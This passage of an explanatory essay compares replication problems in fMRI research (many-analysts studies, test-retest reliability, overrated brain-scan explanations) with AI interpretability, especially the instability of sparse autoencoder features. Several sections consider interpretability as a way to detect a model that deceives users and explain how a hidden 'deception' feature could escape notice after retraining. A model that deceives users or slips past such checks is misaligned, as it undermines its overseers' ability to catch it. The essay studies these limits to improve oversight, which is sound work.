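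*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives an example small enough to check by hand. A network receives an input X, which is 0 or 1. Two components, A and B, each copy X, and the network outputs A OR B, which is 1 if either component is 1. The output therefore always equals X. To find which components form the circuit, a researcher tries each possible set and ablates the components outside it by setting them to 0.

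A and B each equal X, so the output equals X whether we keep only A, only B, or both. The empty circuit fails because it always outputs 0. Three circuits fit perfectly, and ablation cannot distinguish between them. Preferring the smallest circuit still leaves a tie between A alone and B alone, and no unbiased rule can break it because the two components are interchangeable.

The researcher can make progress by setting single components to chosen values. Suppose that X is 0 and the researcher sets A to 1. The real network now outputs 1. The circuit that contains only B has no working A, so it ignores the change and predicts 0. Setting B to 1 rules out the circuit that contains only A in the same way:

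| | X = 0 | X = 1 | X = 0, A set to 1 | X = 0, B set to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Real network** | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A only | 0 | 1 | 1 | **0** |
| B only | 0 | 1 | **0** | 1 |
| A and B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Neither | 0 | **0** | **0** | **0** |

Bold zeros mark wrong predictions. Only the circuit with both components matches the real network in every column.

If 70 teams used ablation to look for the smallest circuit in this network, and their software broke ties at random, about half would report A and half would report B. If they all used a program that breaks ties alphabetically, all 70 would report A, but that answer would be just as arbitrary. Pooling the results would not help either, because it would only confirm the split. In the fMRI study, by contrast, pooling revealed effects that most teams had missed.

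Disagreement caused by noise or by analysts' settings should shrink as researchers add data and average over reasonable settings. If rival circuits still fit equally well, the researchers need a different experiment. The choice of experiment is obvious in the example, but in a large network a backup pathway may be active only in certain contexts, and nobody knows in advance which interventions would expose it.

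Researchers could decide that they don't need a unique explanation, only one that lets people predict or control the network. Méloux and Portet's group discuss this option. That may be enough for some purposes. But suppose that A and B each produce a dangerous behaviour and that a developer has found only A. If the developer disables A, the behaviour continues because B still produces it. The developer might conclude that A was harmless, and a second developer who disabled only B might conclude the same about B.

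### What a many-analysts study of interpretability would need

The fMRI study would be a good model for a test of interpretability. The organisers would fix one model, one behaviour and one range of prompts, and recruit teams that have published in the field. Each team would test claims precise enough to be proved false, such as that three particular attention heads carry a person's name to the end of the sentence. The teams would use their normal methods and submit a finished circuit and a score for every component. The organisers could then tell whether two teams' circuits differed because their scores differed or only because they chose different cutoffs. They could also ask the teams to bet on each other's answers, to see whether interpretability researchers are as optimistic as the neuroscientists were.

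Such a study could improve on the original by including networks for which the correct answer is known. Neuroscientists did something similar for positron emission tomography (PET), which tracks a radioactive tracer through the body. *Reproducibility of findings in modern PET neuroimaging* reports that participants received simulated data and that different choices of analysis still led to different findings. Interpretability researchers could build a small network with a mechanism they designed and give it to teams alongside a random network that has none, without saying which is which. Auditing games, in which several teams look for a flaw that other researchers planted in a model, also have a known answer, but they mainly test whether a team can find the flaw.

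A third network should have two pathways that are each sufficient to produce the behaviour, like A and B. A team that used only ablation could correctly report that either pathway is enough. If it named one of them as the mechanism, the organisers would know it had gone beyond its evidence, even if every other team had named the same one.

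## Does a finding hold up in a second scan or a second training run?

The 70 teams in the fMRI study all analysed the same scans. A second session with the same 108 people would have produced different scans, because people's attention and familiarity with a task change and the scanner adds noise. **Test-retest reliability** is how closely repeated measurements of the same subjects agree. A doctor who wants to use a scan to tell one patient something needs high reliability, because if the patient's score is high in March and low in April with no change in health, the doctor can't rely much on either scan.

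Researchers usually express reliability as an intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), which compares the differences between people with the differences between each person's own scans. For two sessions, a common version is

ICC = (B − E) / (B + E)

where B is twice the variance of the people's averages and E is half the variance of their changes from one scan to the next. An ICC of 1 means that the differences between people were identical both times. An ICC near 0 means that they were no larger than noise would produce. In an invented example, four people have these responses in one brain region:

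| | First scan | Second scan | Average | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 11 | 12 | 11.5 | +1 |
| Ben | 10 | 8 | 9 | −2 |
| Cal | 9 | 10 | 9.5 | +1 |
| Dee | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

Here B is 2.33 and E is 1, so the ICC is 1.33/3.33, or 0.4. The group average is 10 on both scans and everyone is far above zero, so the task clearly activates the region. But Ben ties for second on the first scan and comes last on the second.

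### Good averages, poor measurements of individuals

Real fMRI tasks are about as reliable as this example. *What Is the Test-Retest Reliability of Common Task-Functional MRI Measures?* (Elliott, Knodt and colleagues, 2020) pooled 90 experiments from 56 articles. Where researchers had reported every ICC they calculated, the average was 0.397. By the usual conventions, an ICC below 0.4 is poor, clinical use requires 0.8, and interpreting one person's score requires 0.9. In 13 of the experiments, researchers had reported only the ICCs that passed some threshold, and this selection inflated the average to 0.705.

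Some of the pooled studies used old scanners, so Elliott and colleagues also analysed two recent datasets, choosing the brain regions in advance. In the Human Connectome Project, 45 people had done seven tasks twice, about 140 days apart, and the average ICC was 0.25. In New Zealand's Dunedin Study, 20 people had done four tasks twice, and the average was 0.31. A language task had the highest ICC of the 11 tasks, at 0.485. The samples were small, so the figures for single tasks are rough. Structural MRI of the same groups was far more reliable, with ICCs of about 0.95 for the average thickness of the cortex and over 0.99 for its total surface area.

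All 11 tasks produced the expected activity in the group average. A clear average often comes from a task to which everybody responds in much the same way, and that similarity lowers the ICC. Suppose Ana's scores were 6 points higher on both days and Ben's were 6 points lower. The scans would be as noisy as before, but the ICC would rise from 0.4 to 0.97 because the people would differ much more. The group average would still be 10, but the evidence for it would be weaker. On the first scan, the test statistic (the average divided by its uncertainty) would fall from about 24 to under 4.

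Elliott and colleagues argue that neuroscientists designed their tasks to minimise differences between people and then used the same tasks to measure those differences. Behavioural tests can have the same problem. In the Stroop test, people name the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour. Almost everyone slows down, yet the test's reliability is only about 0.45. Subtracting one condition from another also lowers reliability, because the difference contains the noise of both measurements and loses much of what was stable in them.

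### How many people does a study need?

Unreliable measurements make real relationships harder to detect. With an ICC of 0.397, a study needs more than 214 people for an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.3 between brain activity and behaviour, even if it measures the behaviour perfectly, but the median fMRI study had about 28.

The true correlations were also much smaller than that. *Reproducible brain-wide association studies require thousands of individuals* (Marek, Tervo-Clemmens and colleagues, 2022) used three datasets totaling about 50,000 people. It correlated cortical thickness and connectivity (how much activity in different regions rises and falls together) with traits such as cognitive ability and psychiatric symptoms. In 3,928 children, the median correlation was 0.01, and only the top 1% were above 0.06. The largest correlation that replicated in other children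 was 0.16.

With 25 people, chance can easily move a correlation by 0.5 in either direction, so two small studies can reach opposite conclusions about the same trait. In samples of under 500, only about 5% of significant results replicated in a second sample of the same size, compared with 25% in samples of 1,964. Correcting for multiple comparisons, the remedy for false positives like those in the dead salmon scan, lowered the replication rate further. As Yarkoni had argued, small samples and strict thresholds together select exaggerated correlations, which a second study is unlikely to reproduce.

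Better scans would help only to a limited extent, because a measurement can be very repeatable and still have little to do with the trait a researcher is studying. Cortical thickness is among the most reliable measures in neuroscience, yet on average it predicted behaviour less well than connectivity did.

Marek and colleagues call for thousands of people only in studies of how differences between brains relate to differences in ability or mental health. They found that 25 people are enough to map the average organisation of the brain, and they recommend studies that compare the same people before and after some change.

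### The replies, and longer scans

Critics of both papers argued that better measures exist. *fMRI can be highly reliable, but it depends on what you measure* attributes the low ICCs that Elliott and colleagues found to small samples and outdated single-region measures. It cites eight studies of pain and one of emotional pictures, in which patterns across many voxels had ICCs above 0.75. Those figures are for short intervals, which are an easier test than 140 days. The commentary also points out that not every use requires stable differences between people, since a measure of whether someone is in pain now should change when the pain stops.

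Spisak, Bingel and Wager (2023), in *Multivariate BWAS can be replicable with moderate sample sizes*, accepted that correlations with single brain measures need very large samples, but disagreed with Marek and colleagues about models that combine many measures. Marek's group had tested such models on the people used to train them, and the average correlation fell from 0.46 to 0.17 in new people. Spisak's group instead trained each model on part of the sample and tested it on the rest, which removed the inflation. With 75 to 500 people, they got replicable predictions for five of six characteristics, or three of six with Marek's algorithm. One of the five was age, and the data came from young adults in a single high-quality project, so they warn against generalising too far.

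Researchers can also scan each person for longer. In Marek's three datasets, the reliability of connectivity was 0.39 where people spent six minutes in the scanner and 0.79 where they spent an hour. Ooi, Orban and colleagues (2025), in *Longer scans boost prediction and cut costs in brain-wide association studies*, calculated how to balance scan length against sample size. When they scanned 200 people for 14 minutes each, their predictions of cognitive ability correlated at 0.33 with the real scores. Lengthening the scans to 58 minutes raised the correlation to 0.40, while enlarging the sample to 700 people instead raised it to 0.45. Because recruiting more people is expensive, they recommend scans of at least 30 minutes.

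A few studies scan the same people many times. Lynch and colleagues scanned people with depression up to 62 times over a year and a half, as Buehler, Zhang and Roiser (2025) describe in *A commentary on frontostriatal salience network expansion in individuals in depression*. Lynch's team mapped each person's networks separately instead of assuming that everyone's brain follows the average layout. They found that the salience network, a set of regions that respond to important events, took up more of the cortex in people with depression. According to Dukart, Lotter and Eickhoff (2024), in *Moving towards precision psychiatry*, the expansion was stable over time and already present in children who later became depressed.

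fMRI can measure an individual reliably, given enough hours in the scanner, but that doesn't make it a diagnostic test. Dukart and colleagues note that depression still has no validated biomarker for early diagnosis, prognosis or monitoring. A stable trait might help identify people at risk, but it would be less useful for the follow-up scan in Amodei's analogy, where the doctor wants to see whether the drug is working.

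### Four ways to repeat an interpretability finding

"Again" can mean several things for a neural network. A researcher can:

1. run the same model on the same input;
2. keep the model and retrain the interpretability tool;
3. train the same architecture from a new random seed, the number that determines its random starting weights;
4. examine the next version of the model.

Running the same model on the same input should give the same activations, apart from tiny rounding differences that arise when chips add numbers in a different order. No fMRI scan is nearly this repeatable. But repeatability doesn't show that a probe or a feature is labeled correctly, since a thermometer stuck at 20 degrees also gives the same reading every time. Repeating a conversation is also less exact than repeating an input, because chatbots usually choose their words partly at random, and once two replies differ,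 so do the activations. Rewording a prompt is closer to scanning a person again on another day, and when Méloux and colleagues reworded prompts, the circuits they found changed.

### The same model, a new dictionary

Retraining the tool produces much larger differences. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of sparse autoencoders on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random seed. Each feature has one direction that the autoencoder uses to detect it and another that it uses to rebuild the activations. Paulo and Belrose used an algorithm to find the best one-to-one pairing between the two autoencoders' features, once for each kind of direction. They counted a feature as shared only if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time. Cosine similarity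 is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, and 0.7 corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees. Two random directions would rarely be that similar, because in a space with hundreds of dimensions they are almost always nearly perpendicular.

By this standard, two autoencoders trained on Pythia-160m shared 42% of their roughly 32,000 features. On Llama 3 8B, a much larger model, two autoencoders with about 131,000 features each shared only 30%. Paulo and Belrose then trained seven more autoencoders on the Pythia model. About 35% of the features in any one of the nine had no counterpart in the other eight.

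Some of the unshared features were still interpretable. One autoencoder had a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its explanation predicted its activity well. The most similar feature in the other autoencoder responded to single characters inside longer, often non-English, words. Paulo and Belrose concluded that an autoencoder's dictionary is a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of the activations, not a complete list of the features the model uses.

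Earlier results were more encouraging. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) reported that its training runs were robust to changes of seed, and Paulo and Belrose mention overlaps of more than 90% in earlier work on GPT-2. Those dictionaries were smaller, and their autoencoders used an older design, ReLU, which penalises activity. Paulo and Belrose mostly used TopK autoencoders, which keep a fixed number of features active at a time.

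Three later groups also retrained TopK autoencoders on small language models. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argued that researchers should routinely measure consistency and that high consistency is achievable. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained three at each of three levels of sparsity. Their headline numbers measure different things:

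| Study | When features count as the same | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Same partner by both directions, each with a cosine of at least 0.7 | 30% or 42% shared by two runs |
| Song and colleagues | No cut-off; average cosine over the best one-to-one pairing | Average of 0.80 |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | Rebuilding directions with a cosine of at least 0.7 | 52% recur in at least 95% of other runs; 10% in at most 5% |
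| Lim and colleagues | Rebuilding directions with a cosine of at least 0.7 | 64%, 56% or 3% recur in both other runs, with 64, 128 or 256 features active at a time |

Song's 0.80 is an average cosine similarity, not the share of features that recur. If half the pairs had a cosine of 0.95 and the other half 0.65, the average would be 0.80, but only half would pass a cut-off of 0.7. Average similarity between runs also rose with frequency, from 0.51 for the rarest features to 0.96 for the most common. This could be a problem for safety work if the concepts that matter most, such as a plan to deceive a user, seldom come up in the training text.

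Cosine similarity seems to capture something about meaning. Song and colleagues asked a language model to rate the similarity of paired features' explanations from 1 to 10. The pairs with the highest cosine similarity scored 8.3 on average, and those with the lowest scored 1.7. Lim and colleagues found that matched features were also active on the same words, with a typical correlation of 0.90.

### Can better training solve the problem?

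Longer training helps up to a point. In Gerasimov and colleagues' experiments, the share of features that almost never recurred fell at first, then levelled off at about 8%. The choice of autoencoder matters too, though researchers disagree about which is most consistent. Song and colleagues got the highest consistency from TopK designs, after tuning each design for consistency. Paulo and Belrose found the older ReLU design more stable at similar levels of sparsity, as did Gerasimov and colleagues. In the Gerasimov tests, up to 81% of the ReLU design's features were stable and fewer than 1% were unstable, but the design reconstructed activations less accurately.

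Gerasimov's group also pooled the features from several runs, kept the ones that recurred most often as a new dictionary, and trained it briefly. It rebuilt the activations about as well as an ordinary one. Training many autoencoders takes a lot of compute, but Lim and colleagues showed that six simple statistics from a single run can often predict which features are stable. Given one stable and one unstable feature, their method ranked the stable one higher about 87% of the time. The best single predictor was crowding, or how close a feature's direction is to its nearest neighbours in the dictionary. Crowded features were more stable than isolated ones, the opposite of what Lim's group had expected.

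Checking whether features are stable across seeds also helps guard against finding patterns in a model that has learned nothing. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable features collapsed. Many of the features still had explanations that scored well, as in Heap and colleagues' tests.

### Different dictionaries, one space

A defender of sparse autoencoders can reply that two dictionaries may be different and both correct. Suppose that one surveyor describes a house as 3 km east and 4 km north of a church. Another uses northeast and northwest, and puts it 4.95 km northeast and 0.71 km northwest. Both descriptions are exact, and neither surveyor has missed anything. (The 0.7 rule would even count these directions as matches, because the cosine between east and northeast is 0.707. There is more room to differ in higher dimensions.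 A direction midway between three perpendicular axes has a cosine of only 0.58 with each.)

Gerasimov and colleagues found evidence that something like this happens in GPT-2. The unstable features from different runs spanned roughly the same region of activation space, even though their individual directions differed. The researchers then built artificial data from 100 known features, with 80 pointing in general directions and 20 lying in a single plane. Autoencoders recovered the 80 almost perfectly in every run. A feature from the plane recurred in only about a quarter of the other runs, though the plane's location was fairly consistent across runs. The experiment shows that a shared region can cause instability, but not that it explains every unstable feature in a real model. The region in GPT-2 also had many more dimensions than a plane, with an effective dimension of about 60% of the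 whole space.

In another example, from Song and colleagues, an autoencoder had room for 160 features but the artificial data contained only 80. The dictionaries from different runs matched the true features with an average similarity of 0.95, but matched each other at only 0.77. With the spare room, each run could represent the same true feature in a slightly different way.

The reply therefore has some force, but accepting it means giving up much of the reason for using sparsity, which is supposed to select one description out of the many that fit. Song and colleagues cite a theorem that two dictionaries must be identical, except for order and scale, if both reconstruct suitable data perfectly from a fixed small number of features and no two such combinations give the same activations. Real autoencoders do not reconstruct activations perfectly, so the theorem does not guarantee that their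 dictionaries are unique, and a researcher may need some other reason to prefer one.

A feature can still be useful for a particular task even if another training run would not have produced it. If a direction detects fraudulent emails on new examples, or steering along it reliably makes a model more polite, the researcher can save the dictionary and keep using it. Unstable features also matter little for rebuilding the activations as a whole. Removing them did much less damage to the model's predictions than removing stable ones, even though Gerasimov's group removed four times as many unstable features to allow for how rarely they were active. Many of the unstable features responded to fragments of words or punctuation.

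A dictionary cannot be treated as a list of the model's concepts, or used to count them, because a new seed or a larger dictionary would change the list. This matters most for claims that a concept is absent. A safety team might be reassured to find no feature for deceiving users in one dictionary, but another run might have produced one, just as only one of Paulo and Belrose's two dictionaries had the feature for Supreme Court citations. Keeping only features that recur in nearly every run would remove many accidents of training, but it would also remove some interpretable features, and the runs could still agree because they share a bias.

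### A new network, or a new version

Training the whole model again is a harder test, because the network may learn to do the same task differently. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) compared five GPT-2 models trained from different random seeds. They counted a neuron as universal if neurons in the other models were consistently active on the same inputs, based on correlations over 100 million tokens (words or word fragments). Only 1–5% of neurons qualified, and most of these had clear interpretations.

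This figure can't be compared with the 30% for sparse autoencoders, because it concerns neurons, uses activity instead of direction, and comes from separately trained models. It also doesn't mean that 95% of what the models learned was different. If networks spread concepts over many neurons, two networks could learn the same concept without any matching neurons. Lim and colleagues cite earlier work that found similar arrangements of features in different models, especially in the middle layers.

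Large-scale structure seems to recur more often than single neurons do. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) compares four models trained in the same way from different seeds, using maps that group tokens by how the models' attention heads respond to them. The researchers saw an "astonishing degree of universality" in the overall shape, along with differences in detail that they couldn't explain. They judged the matches largely by eye, from the maps and curves, with no fixed cut-off. Neither this work nor Gurnee's shows that whole circuits recur, and two networks with similar maps could compute an answer by different steps.

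Evidence about successive versions of a model is thinner still. The closest comes from *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025), which followed five GPT-2 models through training. More than 80% of the neurons that were universal at one checkpoint, a saved stage of training, were still universal at later ones. Disabling these neurons made the models' predictions significantly worse. But a model's consecutive checkpoints come from a single training run. A new commercial release may have a different size, architecture and training text, which may make a neuron-by-neuron comparison impossible.

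Tools may also need recalibrating when they are applied to a different model. Lim and colleagues fitted their stability predictor to a small Pythia model and applied it unchanged to GPT-2. Given one stable and one unstable feature, it ranked the stable one higher only 41% of the time, worse than chance, because one of its six statistics varied 142 times as much in GPT-2 as in the Pythia model. After they rescaled the statistics, it ranked the stable feature higher 77% of the time.

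These problems affect Amodei's plan to scan a model, retrain it and scan it again. Suppose a developer finds a "deception" feature, retrains the model to remove the behaviour, trains a new sparse autoencoder and finds no such feature. The retraining may have worked, or the new autoencoder may have missed a feature that is still there. On Llama, 70% of features had no match in a second autoencoder trained on the same model. The developer could train several autoencoders on each version and check whether the versions differ more than repeated runs on one version do, much as the ICC compares differences between people with differences between one person's scans. The developer could also check whether the original deception direction still distinguishes honest from deceptive answers in the retrained model, using fresh examples.

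## Do brain-scan words and pictures make weak explanations more convincing?

Researchers can correct a false positive or an unreliable measurement only after somebody doubts it. By the mid-2000s, many scientists suspected that brain scans made people less skeptical. Deena Weisberg and colleagues tested a version of this idea in their widely cited paper *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations* (2008).

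Weisberg's team wrote short descriptions of 18 findings from psychology. One was the "curse of knowledge", the tendency of people who know a fact to overestimate how many others know it. If half the public knows that Hartford is the capital of Connecticut, someone who knows it may guess 80%. The team wrote a good and a bad explanation of each finding, and then a second version of each with an irrelevant remark about the brain:

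| | Good explanation | Bad explanation |
|---|---|---|
| **Without neuroscience** | People struggle to see things as a less informed person would, so they assume that others know what they know | People judge their own knowledge well and make more mistakes about other people's |
| **With neuroscience** | The same, plus a remark that brain scans trace the "curse" to frontal-lobe circuits involved in self-knowledge | The same, plus the same remark |

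The bad explanation only restates the finding. The remark about the brain doesn't improve it, because knowing where something happens in the brain doesn't explain why people misjudge each other.

Eighty-one novices, 22 students in a cognitive neuroscience class and 48 experts rated how satisfying they found the explanations on a scale from −3 to 3. Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues (2024) summarise the results in *Replicating the ‘seductive allure of neuroscience explanations’ effect in a classroom experiment*. All three groups preferred the good explanations. The irrelevant neuroscience raised the novices' and students' ratings of the bad explanations, but not the experts' ratings. It also lowered the experts' ratings of the good explanations.

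The blogger Neuroskeptic admired the work but thought it impossible to say whether the effect was large or small. In Discover's *Critiquing a Classic*, Neuroskeptic also warned readers about a different allure, "that which confirms what we already thought we knew". This proved good advice, especially about a related claim about pictures.

### The picture effect shrinks

Weisberg's participants read about brain scans but never saw one. In *Seeing is believing*, McCabe and Castel (2008) tested the effect of the pictures. They gave 156 students three made-up news articles, one of which claimed that watching television improves maths skills because both activities activate the temporal lobe. This inference is very poor because a shared region doesn't show that one activity helps the other. Each student saw one article with a brain image, one with a bar chart and one with text alone. Students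 agreed most strongly that the scientific reasoning made sense when the article had a brain image, while a bar chart made no difference compared with text alone.

The students may simply have liked a colourful, complicated picture, so McCabe and Castel had another 128 students compare brain images with coloured maps of brain activity that looked less like a brain. The brain images did better, but the evidence was weak. The test statistic was 1.85, which meets the usual 0.05 threshold only in a one-sided test that ignores the possibility of the maps doing better. In a third experiment, 108 students read a real BBC article about detecting criminals with brain scans. Those who saw a brain image agreed more strongly that brain imaging could be used as a lie detector. McCabe and Castel described all these effects as small to medium.

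Other writers were less careful. In *On the (non)persuasive power of a brain image* (2013), Michael, Newman and colleagues quote a medical journal article's claim that brain images "can be extremely misleading". They also quote an education journal article that extended the finding to educators and scientists, although McCabe and Castel had tested only undergraduates.

Michael and colleagues wanted to build on the finding but had trouble reproducing it. They then ran ten experiments with 1,971 people, including university students, high school students, members of the public and paid online workers. They chose the BBC article because it had produced the largest original effect. In five of the experiments, the article included expert criticism of its claims because, oddly, the picture had a larger effect in the original data when criticism was included.

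Only one of the ten experiments found a statistically significant effect, and only just (p = 0.048). When Michael and colleagues combined their results with the original ones, the brain image raised agreement by 0.07 points on a four-point scale, from 2.77 to 2.84, with a plausible range of 0 to 0.14. The difference in the original experiment was 0.26.

Martha Farah and Cayce Hook argued in a 2013 commentary that psychologists had oversold the warning about brain images. They pointed out that McCabe and Castel's bar chart showed only the total activity in the temporal lobe, while the brain image showed that watching television and doing arithmetic had activated similar spots within it. A sensible reader should therefore find the image slightly better evidence for an argument that depends on the two activities having something in common. Farah and Hook had also run three experiments, with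 988 people, and found little or no effect of brain images on how readers judged research. In a press release by Lisa Munoz for the Cognitive Neuroscience Society, Farah said that on this one question "we are reassured".

Farah and Hook suggest that the idea caught on with so little support because it was plausible, because journals may have been less willing to publish negative results, and because it suited psychologists who thought brain imaging was taking their funding.

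All ten replications used the same picture beside the same article about lie detection. Adding participants reduces the noise from differences between people, so the replications give a precise estimate for that combination, but a less certain one for brain images in general. Farah and Hook's experiments help reduce that uncertainty.

### Words do somewhat more

Michael and colleagues wondered whether the public had become more sceptical of neuroscience since 2008, so they repeated Weisberg's experiment five times, with 797 people in all. This time the effect replicated. Irrelevant neuroscience raised ratings of bad explanations by 0.40 points on a seven-point scale. Relative to the length of the scale, this is nearly three times the effect of the picture.

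Explanations with neuroscience may be more convincing because they are longer, and people may mistake length for substance. In *Deconstructing the Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations*, a 2015 paper by Weisberg and two colleagues, 322 people found longer explanations more satisfying, but neuroscience also had an effect separate from length. The same paper describes an experiment by Fernandez-Duque and colleagues in which people preferred explanations with irrelevant neuroscience to those without, and adding a brain image made no further difference. An article about brain scans is already full of neuroscience, so a picture may add little.

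The most complete estimate comes from Elizabeth Bennett and Peter McLaughlin's meta-analysis of 60 experiments from 28 papers, first published in 2023. They found that irrelevant neuroscience, in words or pictures, raised non-experts' ratings by an average of 0.25 standard deviations. If ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person who saw the neuroscience would give a higher rating than a randomly chosen person who did not about 57% of the time, compared with 50% if it made no difference.

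Words had a stronger effect than pictures. Neuroscience raised ratings by 0.28 standard deviations when researchers asked how satisfying or good an explanation was, or how well people felt they understood it, but by only 0.09 when they asked whether people agreed with it. Results from mock juries were inconsistent. In a 2014 experiment by Rhodes and colleagues, neuroscience did not make an argument more convincing or change people's ability to spot its flaw, but it raised their estimates of how well they understood the argument by 0.94 standard deviations.

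Bennett and McLaughlin's contrast between feeling satisfied and being convinced is plausible, but they decided to divide the experiments by type of question only after looking at the data. Also, 11 of the 18 experiments in the "agreement" group were McCabe and Castel's test of the BBC article and its ten replications, which all tested a picture. If pictures have little influence, that group would show a small effect even if words could change people's minds.

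The size of the effect also depends on whether people can compare. Schweitzer and colleagues found in 2013 that a brain image raised ratings by half a standard deviation when people had already seen similar material without one, but had no effect when it came first. The students in McCabe and Castel's first two experiments saw several versions, which may partly explain why they seemed so impressed. Newspaper readers rarely see the same story with and without a brain scan.

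### Recent replications

Väth and colleagues have the longest series of results, because one of them used the "curse of knowledge" example in a compulsory lecture at the University of Göttingen almost every year from 2008 to 2022. In total, 887 biology and biochemistry students each rated one of the four explanations from −2 to 2. Adding neuroscience hardly changed the average rating of the bad explanation (−0.04 without it and 0.07 with it) but lowered that of the good one from 0.83 to 0.28. The results varied so much from year to year that this pattern became stable only after about 400 students.

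The group then ran an online study with all 18 of Weisberg's findings and 430 participants, ranging from people without a high school diploma to professors of neuroscience. People with little expertise rated explanations higher when they included irrelevant neuroscience, and the effect shrank as expertise increased. This agrees with the original study. The most worrying part of Weisberg's result was that neuroscience helped bad explanations more than good ones, but Väth and colleagues found no clear sign of this. They had hoped for 1,000 participants and stopped early, so they may have missed a modest difference.

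Their data also suggest that earlier researchers relied too heavily on a few examples. Ratings varied about as much among the 18 findings as between good and bad explanations. Participants were also not very good at telling good explanations from bad ones. On a scale from −3 to 3, the good explanations averaged 0.89 and the bad ones 0.20, although the bad ones explained nothing. Some experienced academics rated bad explanations 2 or 3.

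A broader theory has replicated less well. In 2016, Hopkins, Weisberg and Taylor proposed that neuroscience appeals to people because it is reductive, meaning that it explains something in terms of smaller parts. If so, adding irrelevant chemistry should make an explanation in biology seem better, and their experiments supported that. But Wilson, Lonergan and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reductive Information Increase Satisfaction With Scientific Explanations?*, could not reproduce the effect in three preregistered experiments with similar and in some cases identical materials. FORRT's *The seductive allure is a reductive allure*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists another failed replication from 2023. That one is weaker evidence against the theory, because its participants also did not clearly prefer good explanations to bad ones (p = 0.062), so the test may not have been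 sensitive enough to detect much.

These failures matter for AI because features and circuits are this kind of lower-level detail. If people generally preferred explanations in terms of smaller parts, we could reasonably expect them to overrate an explanation of a chatbot that mentions its features. If they have no such general preference, the effect found in the neuroscience experiments may be specific to the brain.

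### The hair-dryer that read minds

All these experiments used brief texts on subjects the participants had little reason to care about. In *Empirical neuroenchantment*, Ali, Lifshitz and Raz (2014) gave people a more vivid experience by building a mock brain scanner from discarded 1960s medical equipment and the dome of a salon hair-dryer. They told 58 students that it used a new technology, "Spintronics", to read thoughts.

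Each student chose a two-digit number, a three-digit number, a colour and a country, wrote them down and pocketed the paper. The student then sat under the dome with useless electrodes taped to their face, and thought about each item in turn while a screen showed rotating slices of a brain. Finally, the computer displayed the student's choices, which the experimenter had obtained with a magician's trick.

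About 76% of the students found the procedure believable, rating it at least 4 on a scale from 0 to 6. Twenty-six of the 58 were taking an advanced course on the strengths and limits of brain imaging. Their teacher, a former magician named Amir Raz, had repeatedly told them that this sort of mind-reading was impossible, tested them on it, and performed mind-reading tricks in class. About 65% of them still found the procedure believable. The two percentages imply about 84% for the other 32 students.

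It would be unfair to call all the participants gullible. They had watched a machine in a university laboratory get four answers right, and Ali and colleagues concede that trusting the specialists may have been reasonable. The study also didn't test a mind-reading machine unrelated to the brain, so it can't separate the appeal of neuroscience from the authority of a laboratory.

The study also found that an apparent success on simple items made people more confident about harder ones, for which they had seen no evidence. After the computer appeared to reveal their choices, students in both groups thought it more likely that the scanner could read even more complex thoughts. Something similar could happen with AI. A visitor who watches a researcher turn up a "Golden Gate Bridge" feature, and then hears the chatbot talk about the bridge, has seen a real effect. But the visitor might then assume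 that researchers can find a "deception" feature just as easily.

### Do people over-trust explanations of AI?

Researchers have tested how people react to explanations of AI systems, mostly with charts that show how much each input, such as a person's income, counted towards a decision. These studies come from a field called explainable AI and usually involve much simpler models than chatbots.

In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (November 2026), people saw such charts with and without an explanation written by a language model. With the explanation, they trusted the AI more and felt they understood more. The increase in felt understanding statistically accounted for at least part of the increase in trust. This resembles the neuroscience results, but greater trust is a problem only if it is unwarranted.

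*"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (Correll, Havens and Nourani, 2026) used a model that clearly did not deserve support. It predicted that every Black man would fail the American bar exam and that everyone else would pass. The model was 93.7% accurate, which is lower than the 94.8% it would have achieved by predicting that everyone would pass.

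The researchers showed 83 people eight candidates and asked them to predict whether each would pass. One group saw only the candidate's profile, the model's prediction and a little about where the model came from. Another also saw accuracy statistics. The third saw all of this plus charts of the candidate's scores and short profiles of similar candidates. All the information was true, but none of it helped people judge whether the model was fair.

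People who saw the full display agreed with the model 83% of the time, compared with about 70% in the other two groups. When the model was wrong, they followed it 89% of the time, compared with 75%. They also reported more trust than the group with the least information. In that group, 12 of 28 people mentioned a problem with race or gender, a higher share than in either other group. Nobody worked out the model's full rule.

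This study is the closest test so far of the worry about interpretability, and it measured what people did as well as how they felt. But the extra material hid a relevant comparison. Correll and colleagues showed the real exam results of similar candidates instead of the model's predictions, which would have revealed that the model failed every Black man. Hiding that comparison can mislead people even if the added detail doesn't impress them. The evidence on fairness ratings was also weak. Of four questions about fairness, only the one about race showed a significant difference between groups (p = 0.035), and that difference would not be significant after correcting for the number of questions.

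Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Without Usefulness*, tried to separate the effect of an explanation's content from the effect of simply having an explanation. They gave written explanations of energy forecasts to two language models standing in for human readers. The explanations did not improve the models' accuracy on any of five tasks, but the models reported more confidence, and a placebo text had much the same effect. This result could matter for interpretability, where researchers often have language models grade explanations of features, but it is not evidence about people. Lukassen and colleagues cite earlier studies in which human users found placebo explanations as satisfying as useful ones.

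Good explanations can reduce trust. *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (2025) compared six common types of chart explaining biased models and found that trust was lower where comprehension was higher. An explanation of a bad model should lower trust in this way. But a developer who chooses among explanations by asking users which one they trust might pick the one they understand least.

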